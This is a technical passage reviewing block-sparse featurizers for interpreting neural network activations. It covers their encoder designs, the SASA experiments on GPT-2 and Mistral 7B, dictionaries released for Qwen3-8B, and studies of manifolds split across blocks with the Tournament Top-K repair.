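All three of Fel and colleagues' designs use the linear decoder from the derivation, $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$. They differ in how they compute the code and in what constraints they put on the dictionary. Two operations on blocks are enough to define them. The first, $\Pi_k$, keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero, as TopK does for single atoms. The other is the *block soft threshold*,

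$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z_g) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\, 0\right) z_g ,$$

which shortens every block by $\theta$ and removes those that were no longer than $\theta$ to begin with. It comes from the group lasso. Writing $W_g$ for the encoder weights of block $g$ and $v_g$ for its offsets, the three encoders are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Vanilla:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(\tilde z), && \tilde z_g = W_g x + v_g,\\
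\text{Grassmannian:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(\tilde z), && \tilde z_g = \gamma\, D_g^\top x, \quad D_g^\top D_g = I,\\
\text{Group Lasso:}\quad & z_g = \mathrm{sh}_{\theta_g}(\tilde z_g), && \tilde z_g = W_g x + v_g .
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an encoder gives three blocks the codes $(3,4)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which have lengths 5, 1.41 and 2. Keeping the two longest blocks leaves $(3,4)$ and $(0,2)$ unchanged and removes $(1,1)$. A soft threshold of 1.5 multiplies $(3,4)$ by $1 - 1.5/5 = 0.7$, giving $(2.1, 2.8)$, and multiplies $(0,2)$ by $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$, giving $(0, 0.5)$. It removes $(1,1)$, whose length is below 1.5. Both rules keep the same two blocks here, but the soft threshold increases the ratio of their lengths from 2.5 to 7.

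Neither rule changes the direction of a block that survives, so a weekday represented by an angle on a circle would stay the same. Rules that act on single coordinates can change the direction. Keeping the four largest of the six coordinates would keep only one coordinate of $(1,1)$ and turn it by 45°. Subtracting 1.5 from each coordinate would change $(3,4)$ to $(1.5, 2.5)$, a turn of about 6°.

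The Vanilla design has the fewest constraints. Its encoder and decoder are separate, so it can correct for overlap between blocks. If two directions from different blocks have a cosine of 0.3 and an activation contains both at strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction gives 1.3. A separate encoder can learn a vector that has a dot product of 1 with one direction and 0 with the other, though it cannot cancel every overlap when there are many more directions than dimensions.

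The directions in a Vanilla block need not be perpendicular or equally long, which makes the length of a code harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues only require that their squared lengths add up to at most 1, since otherwise a block could rank higher in the selection by doubling its coordinates and halving the lengths of its directions. Suppose a block has two perpendicular directions with lengths 0.8 and 0.6. A contribution of length 1 needs a coordinate of 1.25 along the first or 1.67 along the second, so two equally strong contributions get different ranks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a follow-up on models that control robots, multiplies each code's length by the overall size of its decoder block when selecting blocks. This corrects for differences in scale between blocks, but not for unequal lengths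 within a block.

The Grassmannian design avoids the problem by keeping the directions in each block perpendicular and at length 1, so the length of a code equals the length of its contribution, as in the derivation. It is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The design reuses the decoder as its encoder, which roughly halves the number of parameters but leaves it unable to correct for overlap between particular blocks. In the example above, it would start from the inflated projections of 1.3. A single learned scale $\gamma$, shared by all blocks, adjusts only the overall size of the projections. Training gradually pulls the directions away from right angles, but restoring the right angles every 20 steps was enough to correct this.

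The Group Lasso design replaces the fixed count of blocks with learned thresholds $\theta_g$ and adds a penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths to the loss. This makes the objective smoother and lets the number of active blocks vary between activations, so a nearly empty image patch could use two blocks and a crowded one twenty. But the threshold shortens every surviving block, a defect it shares with the L1 penalty in ordinary SAEs. The level of sparsity is also harder to control. Fel and colleagues found it easiest to apply the penalty only while the number of active blocks was above a target. They regard this as a practical fix that needs a more principled replacement.

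All three designs are trained on squared reconstruction error, with activations scaled to a typical length of $\sqrt d$. An auxiliary loss trains the next $k$ blocks in the ranking to reconstruct the error left by the active blocks, so blocks that are never selected still receive a training signal. In the Vanilla design, initializing the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder was enough to prevent most dead blocks.

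The choice between the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs seems to matter little for reconstruction. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both on three models that predict road scenes and plan a car's actions. With 64 active blocks per token, the Vanilla design explained 66.6% of the variance on average and the Grassmannian design 66.3%. An SAE with 64 active atoms explained 59.3%, but it had fewer coefficients, since each block supplies several. These results fit Fel, Kowal and Byun's view that block sparsity itself matters more than how it is implemented.

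Whoever trains the BSF chooses the block size $b$, which in these designs is the same for every block. Reconstruction quality is not enough to guide this choice, because larger blocks always reconstruct better for the same number of active blocks. Fel and colleagues choose a size using description length, and use stable rank to check how much of each block is in use.

### Reading a block

Fel and colleagues use the length $\|z_g\|$ of each active block to measure how strongly a concept is present, like the coefficient of an SAE atom, and the position inside the block to identify which version of the concept it is. On the weekday circle, the length would give the strength and the angle the day.

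Reading the position requires a set of axes, and those that training happens to produce have no special meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore collect the contributions $D_g z_g$ from all the tokens on which a block is active and find their principal components. If the columns of $U_g$ are these components, the new coordinates are

$$y_g = U_g^\top D_g z_g .$$

For images, Fel and colleagues draw two maps over the patches. One shows the length in a single colour. The other uses the first three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches at similar positions in the block have similar colours. For a block that responds to arches, the colour changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and churches.

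Principal components do not always remove the arbitrariness. If the contributions cover a circle evenly, they vary equally in every direction of the plane, so any pair of perpendicular axes can serve as the principal components. Two training runs could both find the weekday plane but put Monday at different angles, and comparing them would require rotating one plot to match the other. Even when the components are well defined, their signs are arbitrary, so one plot may be a mirror image of the other.

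The separation between length and position also depends on where the shape lies. It works for a circle centred on the origin, because every point has the same length. But if a model places temperatures on a line segment centred on the origin, with cold at one end and heat at the other, a mild temperature has a length near zero. The selection would then drop the block, as if the text did not mention temperature. Length can also carry a value, as in the vision model DINOv3, where the length of one block rose and fell with the brightness of the scene.

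Tao and colleagues account for this by scoring each block in two ways. Their *strength readout* is the length of the block's decoded contribution, which also avoids the problem with unequal axes in the Vanilla design. Their *direction readout* is the signed size of that contribution along one direction in the block, fitted to a labelled concept such as cars or traffic lights. Two contributions can be equally strong but point in different directions, so the direction readout may separate two attributes that look identical in the strength readout. Unlike principal components, however, the direction readout needs labels.

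### A flat subspace, not a curve

A BSF learns only the flat subspace containing a manifold, because its derivation assumes that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely anywhere in a ball. For a circle, this prior gives the same density to points on the circle, at its centre and everywhere between. A prior that encoded the circle would favour points at the right distance from the origin. None of the three training losses contains a term that does this, and the decoder can produce any point in the plane.

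A block that holds a circle can therefore have the same directions as one that holds a filled disc, and only the coordinates of real activations distinguish the two. The intrinsic dimension can't be inferred from the block size either. A helix needs a block of three directions, although one number is enough to locate a point on it. A block of size $b$ can hold shapes of any intrinsic dimension up to $b$, if their span dimension is at most $b$.

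Some known manifolds would not fit in a three-dimensional block. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions, so it would need at least two blocks. Nothing in the loss would link those blocks, so the problem of regrouping would remain on a smaller scale.

Finding only the subspace still helps, because it narrows the search for a curve from thousands of dimensions to two or three. The code also separates the block's contribution from those of the other active blocks, as far as the encoder allows. Fitting a curve to the resulting points is much easier than finding one in a sum of many unknown contributions.

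### Recovery of known shapes

Fel and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether training finds the right subspaces. Their data was much like that of Bhalla and colleagues, with the same eight kinds of shape, four shapes active at a time, and a 128-dimensional space. They used 128 shapes, or factors, instead of 48. Half of the factors were line segments. They centred every factor on the origin and added no noise. They trained on 300,000 activations and evaluated on another 100,000.

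This made the space more crowded than in the earlier test. The factors' span dimensions add up to about 237, nearly twice the number available, so the factors were in superposition. But only four were active at a time, and together those needed about seven dimensions on average.

To score a featurizer, they matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted when the factor was present. They then reconstructed the factor's contribution from that block alone and measured the variance explained on activations that contained the factor. For the SAE, they used the best-fitting atoms, as many as the dimension of the factor's span (two for a circle, three for a sphere). A least-squares fit using the true subspaces of the active factors served as a ceiling and scored about 0.99.

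All three BSFs came close to this ceiling, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.97, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. Plots of individual factors showed recognizable shapes for the BSFs and scattered fragments for the SAE. The BSFs reached these scores in a single pass through the encoder, without the step-by-step selection that Eldar and Bölcskei analysed.

The SAE in this comparison was a Vanilla BSF with blocks of size 1, so its coefficients could be negative. It therefore needs only two atoms to represent a circle, while an SAE with a ReLU needs four, so the limit on the number of atoms is fairer to it. The limit is still strict, because an SAE that spread a circle across eight atoms would score badly even if those atoms together reconstructed it perfectly. The BSF also had at least one spare direction per block, because the best Vanilla setting used blocks of four directions and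 no factor spanned more than three.

Curvature may not fully explain the SAE's deficit. Half of the factors were line segments, and a single signed atom can represent a segment exactly. If the SAE had recovered every segment perfectly, an overall average of 0.53 would mean that it averaged only 0.06 on the other shapes. Either it recovered almost nothing of those shapes, or it also recovered the segments imperfectly, perhaps because its atoms mixed several factors. Separate averages for segments and other shapes would show which.

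The BSFs' high scores also depended on favourable settings. Fel and colleagues varied the block size, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, then reported each featurizer at its best configuration. The best Vanilla configuration had 256 blocks, twice the number of factors, and four active blocks, the same as the number of active factors. In a real model, nobody knows how many factors there are or how many are active. On similar synthetic data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports an average score of only 0.77 for the Grassmannian design, with some factors split between two blocks.

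The synthetic factors satisfy nearly every assumption in the derivation. They lie in small subspaces, add together, and are active almost independently. The curved shapes do not fill their subspaces evenly, but the BSFs still recovered them, which suggests that the uniform ball is a harmless simplification. Language may depart from the other assumptions more seriously. Fel and colleagues suspect that because concepts in language and video may be hierarchical or unfold over time, applying block sparsity to them directly would be a mismatch, much as an SAE is a mismatch for manifolds. A BSF encodes each token on its own, so it cannot represent how a concept develops across tokens.

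## Block and subspace autoencoders trained on language models

Despite Fel and colleagues' doubts about language, two projects have applied block sparsity to text. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a featurizer much like a BSF on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, with blocks of 2 to 8 directions. A pseudonymous developer then released a BSF for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and a revised version followed within days. Both versions use blocks of 64 directions, so their blocks can be expected to represent different things than Dalili and Mahdavi's smaller ones.

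### A penalty on the dimensions of a block

Dalili and Mahdavi designed the *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA) to prevent the splitting that they had predicted for ordinary SAEs. In the notation used for BSFs, it computes

$$\tilde z_g = W_g x, \qquad z = \Pi_k(\tilde z), \qquad \hat x = \sum_g D_g z_g .$$

Selection and decoding work as in the Vanilla BSF. The training loss is

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g W_g\|_* ,$$

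averaged over activations, plus an auxiliary loss that keeps rarely selected blocks in training. The matrix $D_g W_g$ turns an activation into the block's contribution. Its *nuclear norm*, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the block transmits each of up to $b$ perpendicular directions. The penalty pushes the singular values of directions that contribute little towards zero.

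Without this penalty, SASA would be almost identical to the Vanilla BSF, except that the latter adds encoder offsets and limits the lengths of the decoder's directions. SASA's loss, as stated, doesn't limit these lengths, so rescaling a block could move it up the ranking without changing the penalty. The Grassmannian BSF differs more. It has a shared encoder and decoder, and its directions are all the same length, so it can't switch off unneeded dimensions.

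The block size is still chosen by hand. It is meant to be at least as large as the largest expected feature, with the penalty removing the excess dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic features with 1 to 8 dimensions, using blocks of 10. They measured a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty reduced the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. The reduction was larger for the smaller features, as intended, but 4.2 is still a poor estimate of the size of a one-dimensional feature.

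The penalty also discourages splitting. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one active block per point, a single block that spans the plane can reach a loss of 0.19. If two blocks divide the circle, one reconstructing the points nearer the horizontal axis and the other those nearer the vertical, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. Each block needs both dimensions to reconstruct its share, so the penalty counts the plane twice.

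Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general result for a feature of $q$ dimensions whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $r$. If each block has at least $q$ directions, only one block is active, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $r^2/q$, then every optimal solution puts the whole feature in one block. The theorem covers only a single feature, so it doesn't rule out merging separate features into one block, which a limit on active blocks favours. The nuclear norm doesn't discourage merging either, since two perpendicular one-dimensional features add the same amount to the penalty whether they share a block or occupy separate ones.

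Blocks can also keep features together without the penalty. On the synthetic activations where a TopK SAE had used hundreds of atoms for a sixteen-dimensional feature, SASA with $\lambda = 0$ needed about two blocks of 8. It explained 83% of the variance in those features, compared with the SAE's 47%. But the SAE explained more of the variance in one-dimensional features (99.6% to SASA's 91.6%) and twelve-dimensional features (94% to 84%). At this level of sparsity, blocks helped mainly where the SAE had too few active atoms for a large feature.

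### Training with fewer tokens

Most of the time spent training a featurizer goes to running the language model. For Mistral 7B, collecting the activations for a million tokens took about 197 seconds, while the SAE's forward and backward passes took about 8 seconds. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that blocks should need fewer activations than SAEs. Estimating a $q$-dimensional subspace to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $q^2 (r/\varepsilon)^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE with one active atom needs at least about $(r/\varepsilon)^{q-1}$ atoms, and each must receive some data. For a circle ($q = 2$), the number of samples the SAE needs grows more slowly than the block's as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the bounds clearly favour blocks only when $q \geq 4$.

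SASA was trained on half as many tokens as published SAEs for the same models and had half as many decoder directions. The *CE score* measures how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Setting the activation to zero gives 0%, and leaving it unchanged gives 100%. On GPT-2, SASA scored 97.1% and the published SAE scored 98.0%. On Mistral 7B, SASA scored 95.1% with 80 active coefficients, and the published SAE scored 94.1% with 285.

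Both published SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of blocks from that of a newer selection rule. It also doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would have performed worse if trained on the smaller number of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B was close to its final quality well before the dictionary stabilized.

### Comparisons on GPT-2 with matched training

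Later experiments at layer 7 of GPT-2 compared SASA with three kinds of ordinary SAE, all trained with the same number of tokens, dictionary size and number of active coefficients. SASA reconstructed less well. With 12,288 directions and 60 active coefficients, its CE score was 97.3%, against 99.2% for TopK. This is unsurprising, because TopK can use any 60 atoms, while SASA with blocks of 6 has to use ten whole blocks.

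The main test measured *absorption*, in which a specialized feature partly replaces a general one. For example, an atom for words that begin with S may be inactive on "snake" because an atom for snakes already encodes the first letter. Dalili and Mahdavi used an existing test on first letters and built a similar one for ten concept families of 4 to 16 members each. The table gives mean absorption in percent (lower is better) for dictionaries of 24,576 directions, at three numbers of active coefficients.

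| Featurizer | First letters, 60 | First letters, 120 | First letters, 240 | Families, 60 | Families, 120 | Families, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

SASA has a large advantage on families, especially when codes are sparse, but its advantage on first letters is inconsistent. With half as many directions and 60 active coefficients, TopK had lower first-letter absorption than SASA, 11.0% against 15.9%. An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer lead for SASA on first letters, with 4.6% absorption against 11.4% for TopK. The Matryoshka results are also odd, because that design sharply reduced a similar failure in Gemma 2 2B. Either its benefit depends heavily on the model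 and settings, or this baseline was not well tuned.

The family test compares a whole SASA block with a single atom, and a block of six directions has more room to represent every member of a family. Block size seems to drive the result. In dictionaries of 12,288 directions with 120 active coefficients, mean family absorption fell from 51.4% for blocks of 2 to 36.0%, 25.5% and 5.1% for blocks of 4, 6 and 8. With blocks of 2, SASA did no better than TopK, which scored 49.7%. Larger blocks were not always better: with 240 active coefficients, absorption was 36.6% for blocks of 6 and 50.5% for blocks of 8.

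In another experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi gave both methods the same number of coefficients. They selected features that identify a family and tested whether their codes also reveal which member is present. In the larger dictionaries with 120 active coefficients, one SASA block predicted the member with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for up to six atoms from the best ordinary SAE. When they allowed four blocks or 24 atoms, accuracy rose to 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for the SAE.

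The selection rule favours blocks, however, because it requires a feature to be active on at least half of the family's examples. An SAE with one atom for each day of the week would identify every day perfectly, but each atom would be active on only about a seventh of the examples, so none would qualify. In the sparsest comparison, raising the limit from six atoms to 24 left the accuracy of all three ordinary SAEs unchanged, which suggests that they had no more eligible atoms. The experiment therefore shows that a single broad block often keeps the family's members distinguishable, but not that the ordinary SAEs failed to distinguish them.

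### A block for time

One block in GPT-2, Group 1473, is active on days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found 35 SAE atoms for days, months and years, in three clusters. Dalili and Mahdavi present the block's six directions as a consolidation of these atoms. Principal components of the block's codes separate the four kinds of time expression.

This block may combine too much. Each of the three clusters had its own circle, and three circles spanning two dimensions each would exactly fill the block's six dimensions. If the block does contain all three, a high length shows only that some time expression is present, and someone still has to separate the circles. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't supply interpretable coordinates within it.

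They show the months in calendar order around a circle, but they obtained this picture by fitting a projection from the block's codes to evenly spaced calendar positions. The fit used only twelve points, the average code for each month, and each code has six coordinates. Ordinary least squares would therefore explain about 55% of the variance on average even if the target positions were random. The order of the seasons isn't further evidence, because each season's position is the average of its months' positions. Leaving out one month at a time and predicting its position would be a better test.

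The team tested whether blocks affect the output of Mistral 7B. They chose the block of eight directions at layer 8 that best detected month names, and another for weekdays. Each prompt named a day or month and then repeated the sentence up to that word, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". When they removed the weekday block's subspace at the first "Monday", the total probability of weekday names at the end fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

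The team could also make the model predict day and month names. They replaced the day or month in the first sentence with an unrelated word such as "lamp", then added the block's average contribution for the missing kind of name. At twice the natural strength, the probability of month names rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. These experiments show that the blocks influence which category of word the model predicts. But averaging the contributions leaves a single direction, which an ordinary SAE could also supply, and the team did not compare the two. They also did not move from one day to another inside the block, where a circle should have an advantage over a single direction.

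### Two dictionaries for Qwen3-8B

asher577 (2026), in *bsf_070926*, released a Vanilla BSF for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. It has 4,096 blocks of 64 directions, of which 16 are active on each token, and trained on about 100 million tokens of web text. On 20,000 held-out activations it explained 86.5% of the variance.

That figure is hard to judge without a simpler baseline. Sixteen blocks supply 1,024 coefficients, a quarter of the 4,096 numbers in each activation. Dalili and Mahdavi found that in GPT-2, one fixed subspace spanned by the leading third of the principal components explained 74.5% of held-out variance. The release includes no equivalent figure for Qwen, and no measure of how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

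The dictionary also had only 362 live blocks, about 9% of the total. Roughly eight of these were active on nearly every token and carried about half the energy (in effect, half the squared size of the code). That leaves about eight places per token for the other live blocks. In an automated labelling test, a language model judged whether descriptions of the blocks predicted where they were active. The average scores were 0.717 for identifying passages that activate a block and 0.708 for identifying the tokens within them. About 22% of the scored blocks reached 0.8.

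*bsf_071226* (2026) addresses the dead blocks by changing the selection rule. It halves the number of blocks to 2,048, keeps the block size at 64, and ranks each block by

$$\|\tilde z_g\| + \tau_g$$

instead of by length alone. During training, a controller raises the bias $\tau_g$ for blocks that are active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and lowers it for blocks active on more than half. Between those limits, the bias decays towards zero. The trained biases remain part of the featurizer when it processes new text, and exactly 16 blocks are still active per token.

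Load balancing kept 1,927 of the 2,048 blocks alive and reduced the largest block's share of the energy to 9.3%. But about 1,700 blocks were active near the controller's lower limit of one token in 10,000. Together they filled about 0.17 of the 16 places on an average token, or roughly 1%. About 320 blocks filled the other 99%, slightly fewer than the 362 live blocks in the first version. Load balancing therefore added many rare features and made a few large blocks less dominant, but it did not increase the number of blocks used for most of the reconstruction.

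The labelling scores show the same divide. The average over 1,436 scored blocks reached 0.809 for passages and 0.824 for tokens, but only 0.665 and 0.601 when blocks were weighted by how often they are active. The release reports both and notes that the average over blocks favours rare blocks with clear meanings. The weighted score better describes what someone would find when interpreting a typical token.

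The second version explained 84.8% of the variance at the end of training, compared with 80.3% for an SAE with about 65,000 atoms. However, the BSF used 1,024 active coefficients, while the SAE used only 80. Blocks reduce the number of bits needed to specify which features are active, since choosing 16 of 2,048 blocks takes about 130 bits and choosing 80 of 65,000 atoms takes about 890. But the BSF has 944 more coefficients to transmit, which cancels that reduction once each takes about 0.8 bits. The release does not include a full calculation of description length, which would also count the BSF's smaller reconstruction error.

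### Blocks of 64 and blocks of 3

Fel and colleagues found that blocks of 2 to 4 directions gave the shortest descriptions of activations in the vision model DINOv3. Even when they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used about three. A block this small can plausibly hold one concept and its variations. A block of 64 directions has room for 32 separate circles, or for one broad topic and many of its subtopics.

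Small blocks test whether an activation is a sum of compact concept manifolds, while large ones test something closer to a division into contexts, such as legal writing or computer code, each with its own set of common variations. Good scores for a block of 64 are weak evidence for manifolds, because a broad context could give a clear label and a good reconstruction even if each of its variations were an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

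Some evidence suggests that language models have regional structure of this kind. When Dalili and Mahdavi divided GPT-2's activations into 256 clusters and gave each its own 16 principal components, these explained 84.0% of held-out variance, compared with 74.5% for a single set of 256 components. The result supports moderately large local subspaces, but does not show whether each one contains a single concept.

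Large blocks also make it easier for unrelated features to merge. In synthetic data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found up to three unrelated linear features in one block of three directions. Block size alone doesn't prove that merging occurred in Qwen, since a block can leave most of its directions unused. Measuring the stable rank of the live blocks would help, because a value near 3 would suggest compact concepts in oversized blocks, while a value of 30 would suggest broad contexts or collections of features.

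### Which vision results have counterparts in text

For images, Fel and colleagues found that the best single block detected an object class better than the best single SAE atom. The closest equivalent for text is Dalili and Mahdavi's family test, in which blocks also did better, although mainly the larger ones. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports that the features BSFs find in models combining images, instructions and robot actions include language features.

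The reconstruction results depend on whether one fixes the number of active blocks or the number of coefficients. In vision, larger blocks explained more variance for the same number of active blocks. The second Qwen BSF also explained more variance than an SAE, but it used many more coefficients. In GPT-2, blocks reconstructed less well when the number of coefficients was equal.

Neither text project tested whether the vision results about description length or the typical size of a concept hold for language models. Both featurizers resemble the Vanilla BSF, so they provide no evidence about how the Grassmannian or Group Lasso designs perform on language.

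The evidence that one block can represent a whole manifold is only indirect for language models. In the vision model InceptionV1, one block stayed active for every orientation of a curve and reconstructed the full closed loop. The time block in GPT-2 covers the right words, but Dalili and Mahdavi did not measure how well it reconstructs the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in the same layer. Fel and colleagues also controlled an image generator by moving along manifolds inside blocks. The experiments on Mistral 7B added or removed whole categories, so they did not test whether moving within a block can turn Monday into Tuesday.

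## Failures of block dictionaries and attempted repairs

The dead and always-active blocks in the first Qwen3-8B dictionary were easy to find by counting how often each block was active. A manifold that training has split between two blocks is harder to notice, because each block can look normal on its own. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Jerpelea and Ananthram, looks for such splits in synthetic data, where the true shapes are known. It reports that blocks recover shapes better than regrouped SAE atoms do, but that training still divides some shapes between blocks.

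### Blocks against regrouped atoms

The data come from the "Manifold Zoo", the synthetic collection that Fel and colleagues used. It contains 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, and four of them are active in each sample. In one version the shapes are active independently, and in the other some tend to be active together.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian design, with 256 blocks of three directions and four active blocks per sample. As in Fel and colleagues' test, these settings favour the BSF, and three directions are enough to hold any of the shapes. The SAE had the same number of parameters and 12 active atoms, which matches the 12 coefficients in four blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram also regrouped the SAE's atoms with two methods based on when the atoms were active. One uses partial correlations, which measure how closely two atoms are related after accounting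 for the others. The table gives the variance explained in each shape's contribution, averaged over shapes.

| Featurizer | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, atoms as trained | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When the shapes were independent, regrouping by partial correlation closed about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the BSF. When the shapes were correlated, it closed 56% and ValuePCA closed only 12%, because atoms that are active together may then belong to different shapes. Partial correlations were less affected, probably because they account for the other atoms, as Ising couplings do. The correlation between shapes did not affect the BSF, whose groups are fixed.

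A score of 0.77 is still well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported for their three designs. The choice of design explains part of the difference. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* includes a rerun on a reconstructed version of the zoo, using blocks of four directions, in which the Vanilla design averaged 0.97, Group Lasso 0.93 and Grassmannian 0.87. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied the Grassmannian design, which does worst on this task, and gave it one direction fewer per block. The amount of splitting they found may not apply to the other two designs.

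### One manifold in two blocks

To see whether the failures were consistent, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same data from different random starting points. Lines, spheres, helices and tori were each recovered well by a single block in almost every run. Other shapes, such as circles, disks and Swiss rolls, fitted into one block in some runs and were split between blocks in others. Shapes either reached a variance explained of 0.8 with one or two blocks or fell short even with eight. Each shape fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was too complicated for a block.

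Apart from the split shapes, the dictionaries were stable across runs. Most blocks had a counterpart in another run that was active on nearly the same samples. Correlations between shapes had little effect on which ones split. Lines make up half of the zoo and the method rarely fails on them, so the average of 0.77 understates how often it fails on curved shapes, which are the reason for using blocks.

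Changing the dictionary size did not prevent splits, which appeared with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 blocks would allow exactly one per shape. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks every shape split. This is probably because the selection rule always activates a fixed number of blocks. With four shapes present and eight active blocks, there are two blocks for each shape, and using both does not increase the loss. In a real model, the number of active concepts probably varies between tokens, so a fixed number of active blocks will be more than some tokens need.

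The two blocks hold nearly perpendicular parts of the shape, unlike SAE atoms that tile a shape, which cover different regions of it. On a circle, for example, one block might hold the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. If only the block with the longer code is active at each point, the two together reconstruct 82% of the circle's variance, but each one alone reconstructs only 41%. A split can therefore lower the overall reconstruction much less than it lowers the score for a single block.

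Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Around the third pass through the data, both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same shape. The team measured the overlap between the two blocks' subspaces as $\|D_A^\top D_B\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared cosines between their directions, which is 3 for identical blocks of three directions. The overlap rose to about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs, then fell until the blocks were almost perpendicular.

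Their tentative explanation is that both blocks first learn the directions in which the shape varies most. The blocks are never exact copies, and each learns only from the samples on which it is active, so training reinforces the differences between them. Once they have diverged, each reconstructs variation that the other misses, so gradient descent tends to keep both.

They say they do not fully understand the process. Reconstruction would be best if two perpendicular parts of a shape were active together, but having only four places for four shapes discourages this. The pairs were active together only somewhat more often than chance. Two common training techniques, the auxiliary loss and the gradual change in $k$, were not the cause, since removing either made no significant difference.

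### Tournament Top-K

Their repair, *Tournament Top-K*, changes the selection rule so that two overlapping blocks cannot both be active on the same sample. Training starts with ordinary selection for about 16 passes through the data, which gives blocks time to specialize. After that, the rule works as follows for each sample:

1. Rank the blocks by the length of their codes, and start with an empty set of accepted blocks.
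2. Take the next block $g$ and measure its overlap $\Omega_{gh}$ with every accepted block $h$, counting only the directions that the blocks actually use.
3. If $\Omega_{gh}$ is above 0.1 for some $h$, skip $g$ and record a win for $h$. Otherwise, accept $g$.
4. Stop when the set contains $k$ blocks.

If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins gets permanent priority. Whenever the rule compares the two again, it keeps that block and excludes the other.

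One threshold would not be enough, because many pairs of blocks overlap early in training before settling on different shapes. At that stage, they cannot yet be distinguished from pairs that will split a shape. Because the 0.1 threshold initially identifies a true split only about a third of the time, skipping a block affects only the current sample.

Repeated skipping then separates the two cases. If two blocks hold parts of the same shape, only one can be active on a given sample, and it has to reconstruct the whole shape alone. Each block does this on different samples, so both move towards the same subspace and their overlap rises above 0.5, which pairs do not reach under ordinary selection. If the blocks hold different shapes, each keeps developing separately and their overlap falls below 0.1.

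On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. This is good evidence that many splits can be avoided without labels or larger blocks, but the test used the same synthetic zoo that had revealed the problem. The rule also detects only overlap, so it would miss two blocks that had already become perpendicular. In a language model, it could suppress real features. If two related concepts share some directions and often occur together, their overlap might exceed the 0.1 threshold, and the rule would keep one of them inactive.

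### Merged features and mixed block sizes

Blocks can also merge unrelated features, like the lines in the zoo that shared a three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to fix this with blocks of different sizes, but all four of the ways they tried of choosing the active blocks failed. Their dictionary had 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three, which is exactly two blocks of the right size for each shape, by the count in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*.

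When blocks were selected in the usual way, by the length of their codes, the three-dimensional blocks were active too often because a block with more directions has a longer code on average. Most lines ended up in these blocks, and recovery of the curved shapes collapsed.

Dividing each length by $\sqrt{b_g}$, where $b_g$ is the number of directions in the block, produced the opposite problem, because this rule can favour splitting a correct block into smaller ones. For a point on a circle of radius 1, a block that spans the circle's plane scores $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A one-dimensional block in that plane scores the absolute cosine of the angle between its direction and the point, which is above 0.71 whenever the angle is less than 45°. With two perpendicular one-dimensional blocks, the higher-scoring one therefore matches or beats the correct block at every point on the circle.

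The third attempt subtracted $\lambda b_g$ from each length, with an adjustable $\lambda$, and failed in a similar way. The fourth replaced the quota with JumpReLU thresholds and a penalty on the number of active blocks, and also failed.

A better selection rule may not be enough, because shapes settle into blocks within the first few passes through the data. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a mixed dictionary with every shape in a suitable block would have a lower loss than one with equal blocks. But moving a shape to another block would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent does not move it.

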